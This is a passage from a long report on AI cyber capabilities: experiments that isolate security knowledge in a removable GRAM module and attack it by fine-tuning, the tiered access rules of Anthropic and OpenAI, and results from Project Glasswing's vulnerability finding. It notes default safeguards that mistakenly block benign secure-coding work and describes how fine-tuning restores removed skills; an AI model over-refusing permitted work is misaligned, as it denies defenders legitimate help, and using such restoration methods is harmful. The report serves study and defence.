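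GRAM also did better when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabelled, its average compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. The unlabelled text was a random sample, though. A real classifier would probably make systematic mistakes, such as missing exploit techniques inside ordinary-looking code. Absorption may work less well if the module has never seen labelled text of that kind.

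The cybersecurity data consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. It included no collection of working exploits and no exercises in attacking software. One sentence that Roland and colleagues use to illustrate the removal is about tricking a machine-learning model into misclassifying inputs, which has little to do with breaking into a computer. They also labelled whole datasets rather than individual documents, so a web page about SQL injection counted as general text and was used to train the core. The experiment therefore shows that GRAM can isolate a type of academic writing, which is much easier to label than the skill of exploiting software.

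To test whether an attacker could restore the removed knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens per subject, repeated up to 200 times. Filtering, GRAM and LoRA resisted the attack well, but the unlearned model recovered most of what it had lost. The attack was weak, since O'Brien and colleagues used almost 600 times as much text against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect that more data or computing power would partly restore even filtered knowledge.

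### Larger models and the saving in cost

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They report results with only the virology module on, so cybersecurity was one of the removed subjects. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, models without a subject's module fell further behind an ordinary model on that subject, and fine-tuning restored less of the missing knowledge.

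Some of that apparent resistance comes from the set-up. The simulated attacker always had half a million tokens per subject, while the training data grew with the model. The attacker's share of all the text on a subject therefore fell from about a fifth for the smallest model to about 0.2% for the largest. A real attacker could collect more text to attack a larger model. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

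The growing gap is also relative to how good the model could have been. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models were still better in absolute terms at the subjects they had supposedly lost. An attacker cares about that absolute ability.

Filtering took five training runs to produce the five versions, whereas GRAM took one, a fifth of the training. Filtering would need 16 runs to cover all 16 combinations. But a developer that wants only a public version and one for verified defenders would need two filtered runs, so GRAM would halve the training. LoRA offers the same saving. GRAM is better than LoRA at combining subjects and handling unlabelled text, but Roland and colleagues don't know whether this advantage would hold in larger models or other conditions.

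Even the largest of these models is far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

A developer could also use GRAM for a model with open weights, by deleting the cybersecurity module before release and offering the complete model to verified users on its own servers. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the method as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Defenders could run the public model privately and apply for access to the stronger, complete one. However, the module would be worth stealing, because anyone who already had the core could put it back. In the main experiment, each module was about 6% of the size of the ordinary model.

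### Does the Kimi result undermine the method?

Most of the gain in exploit writing by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro survived the removal of security material, which is a problem for any cybersecurity module. GRAM sends each training example to a module according to the example's label. A programming exercise would be labeled "general", so the core would learn from it, and any hacking skill gained from it would remain with the module off.

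Moonshot's figures suggest that such a switch might do little. If the security material had been used to train only a separate module, and switching that module off worked as well as filtering out the material, verified defenders would have had the version that solved 90.5% of the exploit tasks and the public would have had the one that solved 81.0%. That difference is too small to stop many attackers or to lead many defenders to apply for access.

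The comparison may be too pessimistic, because Moonshot left the security knowledge from pretraining in place, whereas GRAM would steer security text into the module from the beginning. If the module were on while the model trained on unlabelled programming tasks, it might also absorb some of the hacking skill learned from them. But debugging and exploitation overlap so much that the module might absorb useful debugging skill too, making the public version worse at programming. Roland and colleagues don't know how later training affects the separation, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate skills that overlap this much.

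In the online discussion of the work by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, readers asked whether GRAM would still help once models could work out missing knowledge for themselves. One reply argued that it would, because the developer of a closed model can watch for users who supply large amounts of dangerous material, and because working out the knowledge again takes extra computing power. This is reasonable for virology, where a long series of papers on dangerous viruses might look suspicious. It is weaker for security, because a user looking for flaws can supply ordinary source code, as programmers routinely do. It doesn't address the Kimi problem, because that model had already regained the skill during training and didn't need to work it out from what a user supplied.

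The Kimi result therefore shows that imitating filtering may not be enough to limit a model's ability to exploit software. It doesn't show that GRAM fails to imitate filtering using less compute. A direct test would be to train a model with a cybersecurity module, train it further at length on ordinary programming tasks, and then measure how well it exploits and patches software with the module on and off. If the exploit score with the module off rises as fast as the programming score, verified access will still depend on safeguards around the core model.

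## The rules of the access programmes

When a public model learns hacking skills from ordinary programming practice, its developer has to rely on safeguards and decide whom to exempt from them. The exemption rules published by OpenAI and Anthropic show what applicants have to prove, what they only have to declare, and how much more a model will do for them after approval.

### From an identity check to tiers

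OpenAI began with a general identity check in April 2025, which required organisations that build on its models to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they could use some of the most advanced ones. In February 2026, it launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions on ambiguous requests had got in the way of honest work, and it hoped to reduce the problem by checking who was asking. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme.

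In April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber and planned to extend its access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Most of the first participants named in OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) were large companies, such as Bank of America, Cisco and NVIDIA. OpenAI also gave usage credits to a few specialist firms, including Calif, which three months later rebuilt the wp2shell attack within days of the patch.

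Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with a much smaller group of about 50 organisations, then added about 150 more (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). Each had to meet Anthropic's security criteria. By July the partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it kept the group small because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a wider release. Soon afterwards, it released Fable 5 with its cyber classifiers.

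Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program ran alongside Glasswing. It was free, had a single level of access, and relaxed the safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. In August OpenAI divided its programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers named Blue and Red. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into one programme with three tiers.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the leading developers as converging on selective access. Customers can use Claude through Google, Microsoft or Amazon, but they still have to apply to Anthropic for relaxed safeguards. OpenAI also makes this decision itself for customers who use its models through Amazon's cloud. A defender turned down by either developer therefore can't get around the refusal by buying the same model from a cloud company.

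### What anyone can do without approval

Both developers leave some everyday defensive work open to all users. People without approval can use Claude to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. In October Anthropic also listed finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code and threat modelling, which means working out how someone might attack a system. OpenAI describes its standard level in similar terms.

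The safeguards may be stricter in practice than these lists suggest. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the default safeguards "block most cyber work" and that Anthropic is still trying to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding. The classifiers may also interrupt malware analysis, although Anthropic categorises it as benign. A hospital technician who wants to know what a suspicious file does may therefore have to apply for verified access first.

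It is hard to enforce a rule that users may look for flaws only in their own code. Anyone can download the source code of WordPress and ask a model to review it, and the model can't verify that the user maintains it. The default safeguards therefore mainly block the steps that come after finding a flaw. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* sets out the rules that applied before October. Under those rules, approval lifted the blocks on high-risk dual use, such as exploitation, but not on prohibited uses.

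Some customers can use the strongest models without direct access to them. Since August, organisations on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with ratings and suggested fixes. A person has to approve every patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer a model, and much lower when they receive only a specific output. Anthropic (2026) extended the idea in October with OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free regular scans.

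This is a useful option for a small team that can't show a record in security work. A rated list of unpatched flaws is also valuable to an attacker, but the attacker would still have to write the exploits, which was the hardest part for most models in ExploitBench.

### Anthropic's three tiers

All three of Anthropic's tiers include the same models, among them Mythos 5.2, its most capable cyber model. The tiers differ in how far the safeguards relax and in what an applicant has to show. Anthropic sets these conditions:

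| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, sorting and validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, imitating known attackers, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
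| Evidence | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Also a record of offensive testing | Also authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Login rules | Multi-factor login, which must resist phishing from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant login and company-domain accounts | Also single sign-on |
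| Device, network and staff rules | None listed | Devices the organisation controls, limits on outbound traffic, background checks | Also managed devices with malware protection |

A phishing-resistant login is one that a fake website can't capture and reuse, such as a physical security key. The rules also cover *API keys*, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. Programmers sometimes leave these keys in published code by accident, and anyone who finds one can use the model without logging in. Under Defense Access, keys currently expire within seven days, and from 15 December long-lived keys will no longer work. Anthropic's instructions for the other two tiers conflict. An organisation must declare in its application that it replaces its keys every seven days, but under the set-up steps for Anthropic's developer console it must switch keys off.

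Every administrator of an organisation's console account counts towards its user limit. If the organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes somebody. An organisation with Red Team or Specialized access can add only people on the team it named in its application. But under Defense Access on a Team plan, approval covers every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work.

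**Data retention.** Anthropic normally requires approved users to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse and have staff review automated warnings. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, doesn't yet support the human review that the programme requires, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems that they control.

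**Work for clients.** Approval at any tier covers security work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting under a bounty programme's rules. Serving clients requires a further approval for each service or product. In a *managed service*, the applicant's staff run the model, and clients see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products that hide the model and its raw output from customers. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers give the model instructions, because anyone who bought one could use the model without being vetted.

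Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with "stated malicious intent". That rule stops people who announce their plans, but a careful attacker will describe the same task as a test.

A refused applicant can try again after seven days with better evidence, and Anthropic may withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. Its October rules list several grounds for refusal besides weak evidence, including the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or that a government could force the organisation to hand over access, and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or police. These grounds concern who might end up using the model, which checking the applicant's identity wouldn't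 reveal.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI varies the models as well as the safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the two tiers in August, and the list of models has grown since then. In late November, OpenAI gave these levels of access:

| Models | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
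| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

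Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches, while Red also covers advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's test on Zero Energy, a hardened practice network, and two Astra models passed it. Blue relaxes the safeguards on Sol but normally not on those two Astra models. OpenAI doesn't cite the test as its reason for dividing access this way.

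Even on the models it covers, Blue changes little for offensive work. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of its models on sensitive requests, such as building exploit chains and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Blue removes the classifiers, but GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals remain. An attacker who passes the checks for Blue therefore gains little help with this kind of attack from the model. The figures don't measure how much Blue helps with defensive tasks, which OpenAI designed it for.

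Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme, and pass an identity check. The check includes a government ID and "know your customer" screening, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

Since 1 October, individuals have also needed at least one physical security key, so a thief can't log in with only a password. The secret on the key must be impossible to copy to another device, so a login stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. When a user registers a key, OpenAI checks signed information from it about what model of key it is. A user who loses every key needs a saved recovery code and has to wait 48 hours. OpenAI says its support staff can't bypass this process, so a thief can't persuade them to reset the account.

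**Rules for organisations.** OpenAI reviews organisations separately. It may ask about an organisation's security capabilities, planned work and the accounts it will use, but doesn't publish a list of accepted evidence comparable to Anthropic's. An administrator must then switch on access for particular staff or for a particular *project*, a part of the account with its own keys and settings. The default project isn't eligible, which helps keep the relaxed safeguards from applying to the company's other software. For GPT-6 Cyber, requests must also come from a network address the organisation has registered in advance.

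In the Codex coding tool, the relaxed mode stays off until an approved user turns it on, so approved users can still do ordinary programming under the standard safeguards.

### Three applicants

To see how these rules affect applicants, suppose a bug bounty hunter, a four-person testing firm and a power company's red team each apply to both programmes.

**The bug bounty hunter** works alone and is paid for reporting flaws. Anthropic asks for a paid plan, a description of the work and a physical passport or other government photo ID, and may also ask for a live selfie. It rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital driving licences, and says that Persona, an outside company, holds the ID and the selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. At OpenAI, the hunter also needs a security key and can get only Blue.

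Both programmes help bounty hunters find and confirm flaws, but exploit development falls under Red Team Access and advanced vulnerability research under Daybreak Red. This matters because some bounties, such as Google's for V8, pay for working exploits. The boundary between confirming a flaw and developing an exploit is also unclear, since confirming a serious flaw can mean writing a small exploit for it.

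The hunter could set up a company and apply through it. Anthropic asks a security firm for only one proof in the firm's own name, and one of the accepted proofs is recent credit for a *CVE*, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A one-person company that has reported a flaw could in principle meet that requirement. It would also have to declare that it meets the security rules, including background checks, and Anthropic warns that the right evidence doesn't guarantee approval. Still, the ban on individuals in the Red Team tier may exclude fewer skilled people than it seems to.

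**The four-person testing firm** attacks clients' systems with their permission. If it has no CVE credit, accreditation or membership of a recognised industry body, Anthropic requires all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

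An established firm with half its staff certified can probably meet these conditions, but a new one can't, however skilled its founders are. The firm may get Defense Access while it waits for the rest of the review.

Red Team Access alone doesn't let the firm do its main job, because the systems it works on belong to its clients. It needs approval as a managed service as well, which takes about a week. If it waits for Red Team Access before applying, the two reviews together take three weeks at Anthropic's target speeds, or about a tenth of a 28-week lead over open-weight models. The firm also has to name a security contact and a company officer who takes responsibility for the service.

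OpenAI's rules are harder to apply to this firm. They let approved users test other people's systems with explicit permission, which a penetration tester has. But they also restrict Daybreak to internal use and exclude "customer-facing workflows". A tester who uses the model privately and hands over only a report may or may not comply. OpenAI directs companies with such work to its partner programme, which its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes as a way to bring OpenAI's cyber models into the products and services that security companies already provide. A small firm would do well to get a written answer before using Daybreak on a client's network.

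**The power-grid red team** looks like an obvious candidate for Anthropic's top tier, but running critical infrastructure doesn't qualify an organisation by itself. Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators. For Red Team Access, the power company would have to provide:

- proof of a security programme, such as a recognised certificate or a security obligation that applies to its sector
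- its listing in a sector registry
- the name, leader and approximate size of the testing team
- confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance
- certifications, published work or a redacted test report

For Specialized Access, the company must also show that it has permission to test grid systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. This requires knowing what that lower tier blocks, so in practice the company may have to use it first. Anthropic reviews the application with the US government and sets no target date.

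Approval wouldn't permit every realistic test, because the ban on physical damage still applies. The team could look for a way to take control of a circuit breaker but couldn't use the model to destroy equipment. A power company that mainly needs help with defence might do better with Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which began in October and provides models, threat research and on-site engineers.

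OpenAI has no separate tier for critical infrastructure. The power company would apply for Daybreak Red and, if it needed the most specialised model, for GPT-6 Cyber. Neither OpenAI's published conditions nor its model table distinguishes a team that tests a power grid from one that tests an online shop.

According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), Anthropic reserves Specialized Access for organisations authorised to test safety-critical systems, but existing Glasswing members will move into it without fresh approval for the current models. Anthropic chose many of these members because they make important software, so some may have access to the least restricted tier without meeting its present description.

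### The government's part

Executive Order 14409, issued by the White House in June 2026, is the order that Rosen and O'Brien describe. It gives the US government early access to new models under a voluntary framework. Because the framework is voluntary, it doesn't oblige a developer to vet its customers or to follow the government's preferences about who else gets a model early.

The order's deadline for the framework was in August. Later that month Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to Mythos through Glasswing, focusing on organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Since October the government has also helped review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic's rules for the tier don't mention the order, so this cooperation may be part of a separate arrangement.

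The joint review is useful because a government can often confirm that a company runs part of the power grid, and it may know of threats that Anthropic doesn't. But a foreign power company would have to describe its security testing in a review that involves the US government. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, inside and outside the United States. It doesn't explain what happens if it and the government disagree about an applicant.

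The government has also restricted access through export controls, which are less voluntary. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists an earlier announcement that the controls on Mythos 5 had ended and that Anthropic had restored access for a set of US organisations. Approved defenders can therefore lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to their conduct. A company that relies on one restricted model for its security work should have a second tool ready.

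In what OpenAI has published, governments are mostly users and testers. They have their own application form for Daybreak. In April, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British testing bodies, CAISI and AISI, to examine the model's capabilities and safeguards.

### What the developers check and what they take on trust

A developer can check some of the requirements against an outside record or enforce them with software, but for the others it relies on the applicant's promises.

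| Question | What the developer can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who is applying? | Photo ID and sometimes a selfie, or a business's name, address and registration number | That everyone who later uses a shared account is the person it belongs to |
| Does the applicant do security work? | Certifications, CVE credits, accreditations and public research | That a redacted report describes real work, unless the developer contacts the client |
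| Is the account secure? | Security keys, key expiry, user limits and registered network addresses | Background checks, control of devices and limits on outbound traffic |
| May the applicant attack this system? | Ownership of some linked cloud accounts | Permission from the owner of each target |
| Is the purpose defensive? | Past conduct, and later use where data retention is on | The applicant's description of the work |

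The programmes are strongest in the first three rows. Anthropic asks for links to registries and certification directories that it can check independently, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. OpenAI verifies an individual's security key when the user registers it. But software errors can undermine even these checks. OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process, withdrew Blue access from the affected individuals and asked them to apply again.

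A criminal with a genuine passport and no record could still pass the identity check for Defense Access or Blue. The risk of being traced should deter some attackers, but mostly those who live where the police would act. The lower tiers therefore depend on the remaining safeguards to limit what an approved attacker can do. The Red Team tier also requires a record of earlier work, which takes longer to fake. A criminal group could register a company and wait a year, but it would also need certified testers and plausible evidence of a client.

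In the screening example, vetting stopped 90% of attackers. The published rules can't show whether the real share is close to that, and a single figure for the whole programme would be misleading because each tier will stop a different share of each kind of attacker. A security key is very effective against someone with a stolen password but does nothing about a dishonest account holder. An identity check deters people who need to stay anonymous, while a certificate from a testing body mainly excludes beginners.

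Data retention partly makes up for the weak evidence of intent. If a firm says it tests banks and then spends a week attacking hospitals, a reviewer who reads its stored requests may notice the mismatch. But the reviewer sees only what passes through the model, and the signed permission that distinguishes a test from an intrusion is usually kept in email instead.

The published rules of Anthropic and OpenAI do not require testers to submit proof of permission before each test. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority approves every test, and OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within their authorisation. Checking each contract would require many staff and expose confidential information about clients' security weaknesses.

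A technical check might cover some cases. When an organisation links a cloud account to its Anthropic application, an administrator has to run a command that proves control of the account. A developer could ask for similar proof from the owner of a target, such as a one-time code placed on the website to be tested, before the model would run an exploit against it. This would suit websites and cloud systems, but it wouldn't work for a secret test that the client's own security staff mustn't know about, or for a researcher studying a copy of someone else's software on a laptop.

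## Results from defenders with early access, and attacks over the same months

The best evidence of what approved defenders achieve with cyber-capable models comes from Project Glasswing, whose first members have had Anthropic's Mythos models since April 2026. In August Anthropic described the aim as giving defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models became widely available or reached malicious actors. By that standard, a flaw counts only once users have installed the fix, but most of the published figures count flaws at an earlier stage.

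### What the Glasswing partners found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April launch announcement, gives three examples of what Mythos Preview could find:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without noticing anything wrong
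- a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel that took an ordinary user to complete control of the machine

Maintainers had fixed all of these by the time of the announcement. The examples show that the model could find flaws that people and older tools had missed for decades. Anthropic chose the examples, so they don't show how often the model finds such flaws.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a network that many websites depend on, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The model also helped staff at one bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

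The latest count is much larger. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports 129,000 flaws that partners verified between April and July, plus 5,500 verified flaws from Anthropic's open-source scanning. More than 33,000 of the total, about a quarter, had been rated high or critical by October. The partner figures come from a survey of only some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That multiplier is hard to assess without knowing which partners answered, since those with a lot to report may have been more likely to reply.

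None of these totals shows how many flaws the partners fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch. Some signs suggest that repairs have become faster. According to Anthropic, by May one Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

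OpenAI has given far fewer figures. When it named the first participants in Trusted Access for Cyber in April, it committed $10 million in usage credits but did not say how many flaws had been found or fixed. The best-known discoveries made with its models are individual cases, such as wp2shell. Almost all the numbers on early access therefore come from one other company's programme, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's wider programme has done better or worse.

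### Firefox

Mozilla had the clearest success. Anthropic and SecurityWeek reported that it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, which was already public.

This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the field results come, because Mozilla searched nearly the same code with both models. The search with Mythos Preview was also harder if Mozilla had already fixed the flaws Opus 4.6 found. But Mozilla may have used more computing power the second time, or become better at using such models. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the 271 flaws an attacker could have exploited.

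Mozilla had advantages many software makers lack. It employs people who know the code and can change it without asking anybody, and Firefox can update itself. But finding more flaws also means publishing more fixes for attackers to study, and Ament and colleagues' test with GLM-5.3 showed how cheaply a model can turn Firefox's fixes into exploits.

### What became of the open-source reports

Outsiders can follow the work on open-source software much more closely, because Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of what its models find. It starts with *candidates*, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce a candidate, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check,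 sometimes at their request.

For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check them against the hash.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) record the figures from May, so progress since then can be measured.

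| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and released fixes for about 23. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 findings still unpatched in November, even if no more arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are false alarms and others describe bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Many had also arrived only recently.

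In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before details become public, some fixes had probably not been counted, and the people who fix open-source software were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to the older reports. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 findings would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

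Anthropic also had a backlog. By November it had sent maintainers 1,862 reviewed reports, about 4,100 fewer than the number of findings the firms had confirmed. Some of the unreported findings were already known, but Anthropic says it is holding back many others because it lacks the capacity to report them.

#### How many of the findings are real

The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic sends the most serious-looking ones first, so the confirmation rate may be lower for the rest. The 94.2% also includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that the maintainers won't fix.

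Mythos Preview's severity ratings are less reliable than its ability to find real flaws. By May, people had checked 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved the rating. Cornelißen cites a later comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Overstated ratings can delay more urgent repairs.

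The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a much worse experience than the firms' figures would suggest. In May, project lead Daniel Stenberg and his colleagues spent hours on five supposedly confirmed Mythos findings, which yielded one low-severity flaw. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes a later batch of 34 reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which sends findings without human review. The maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity and had nine left to assess. As a single project that experts have searched for years, curl can't represent the other 679, but its experience shows how much work an unreviewed report can create.

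Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. That saves its maintainers the work of handling them confidentially, but attackers can now read those reports before there is a fix. The wp2shell attack combined two flaws that were more dangerous together than separately, so a public report of a low-severity flaw can still help attackers.

#### Disputed counts

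VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, counted only 217 fixes by November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Cornelißen found that the figures differ because VulnCheck counted entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as "fixed", while the figure of 629 also includes fixes that maintainers released without answering the report. The larger number is the better estimate of repairs, though it is still low.

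VulnCheck also found that the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two on 8 September to 1,670 on 2 November. It attributes the rise to delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. If so, defenders had already lost some of their head start, since an attacker could have found the same flaws. But Anthropic updates the ledger in large, infrequent batches, so part of the rise may only reflect when the duplicates were recorded.

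Attackers are known to have targeted only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, one in Ghost, a publishing system, and one in Rejetto's file server. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if private reporting had worked and users had installed the fixes in time. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what attackers would have done with the same flaws if nobody had fixed them.

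These catalogue counts can't isolate the effect of Glasswing either. In an early count, VulnCheck found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers, but only one of them named Glasswing. The dashboard also combines findings from Mythos with those from other Claude models.

### Why repair stayed slow

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck, and some maintainers have asked the company to slow down its reports. Serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, according to the May update. That average can include only patched bugs, so those still waiting for a patch would raise it.

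Results from ordinary companies suggest that how many flaws get patched depends more on who owns the code than on how strong the model is. In the three weeks after Claude Security became available to them, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. As of May, maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws, although Anthropic had used a much stronger model to look for them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers.

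Anthropic had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills in training. Defenders could still do a lot of useful work with the weakened model, which is modest evidence in favour of capability removal. Nobody gave similar companies an unweakened version, so it is unclear how much more they would have fixed with it.

Careful checking seems to help as well. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted scanner that had reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80% of them. People check each finding and attach a reproducible demonstration before a maintainer sees it. These are the site's own figures from a small sample, and it may have picked responsive projects, but the gap between 80% and 12% is large. For the same reason, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends its unreviewed reports only to projects that already keep up with verified ones.

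Most of the developers' funding has gone to computing. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in Mythos credits to Glasswing and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits for patching and related work. Credits can pay for drafting a patch, but a volunteer still has to find time to check that it won't break anything.

Users still have to install the patches, and administrators have a growing number to handle. A November bulletin from the Czech research network CESNET, *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, lists 318 fixes for Atlassian's office and programming tools and 204 for Google's Chrome. CESNET doesn't attribute them to AI. Chrome can update itself, but administrators have to install the Atlassian fixes on each company's own server and check that everything still works.

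Installation may take even longer for software inside devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and wrote an exploit that could forge a bank's security certificate. The maintainers have fixed the library, but each device maker still has to include the new version in an update, and attackers can study the fix in the meantime. Some maintainers don't announce that a fix concerns security, which may hide the flaw from casual attackers but also from administrators deciding what to install first.

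### The rise in attacks

While defenders worked through these reports, attacks by people using AI agents increased. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said they used existing methods faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

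Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That daily rate was roughly eight times the rate in the spring, when the regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but investigators don't know how much of the rise to attribute to it. Reports can also come in bunches, for instance when a break-in at one service provider affects many of its customers.

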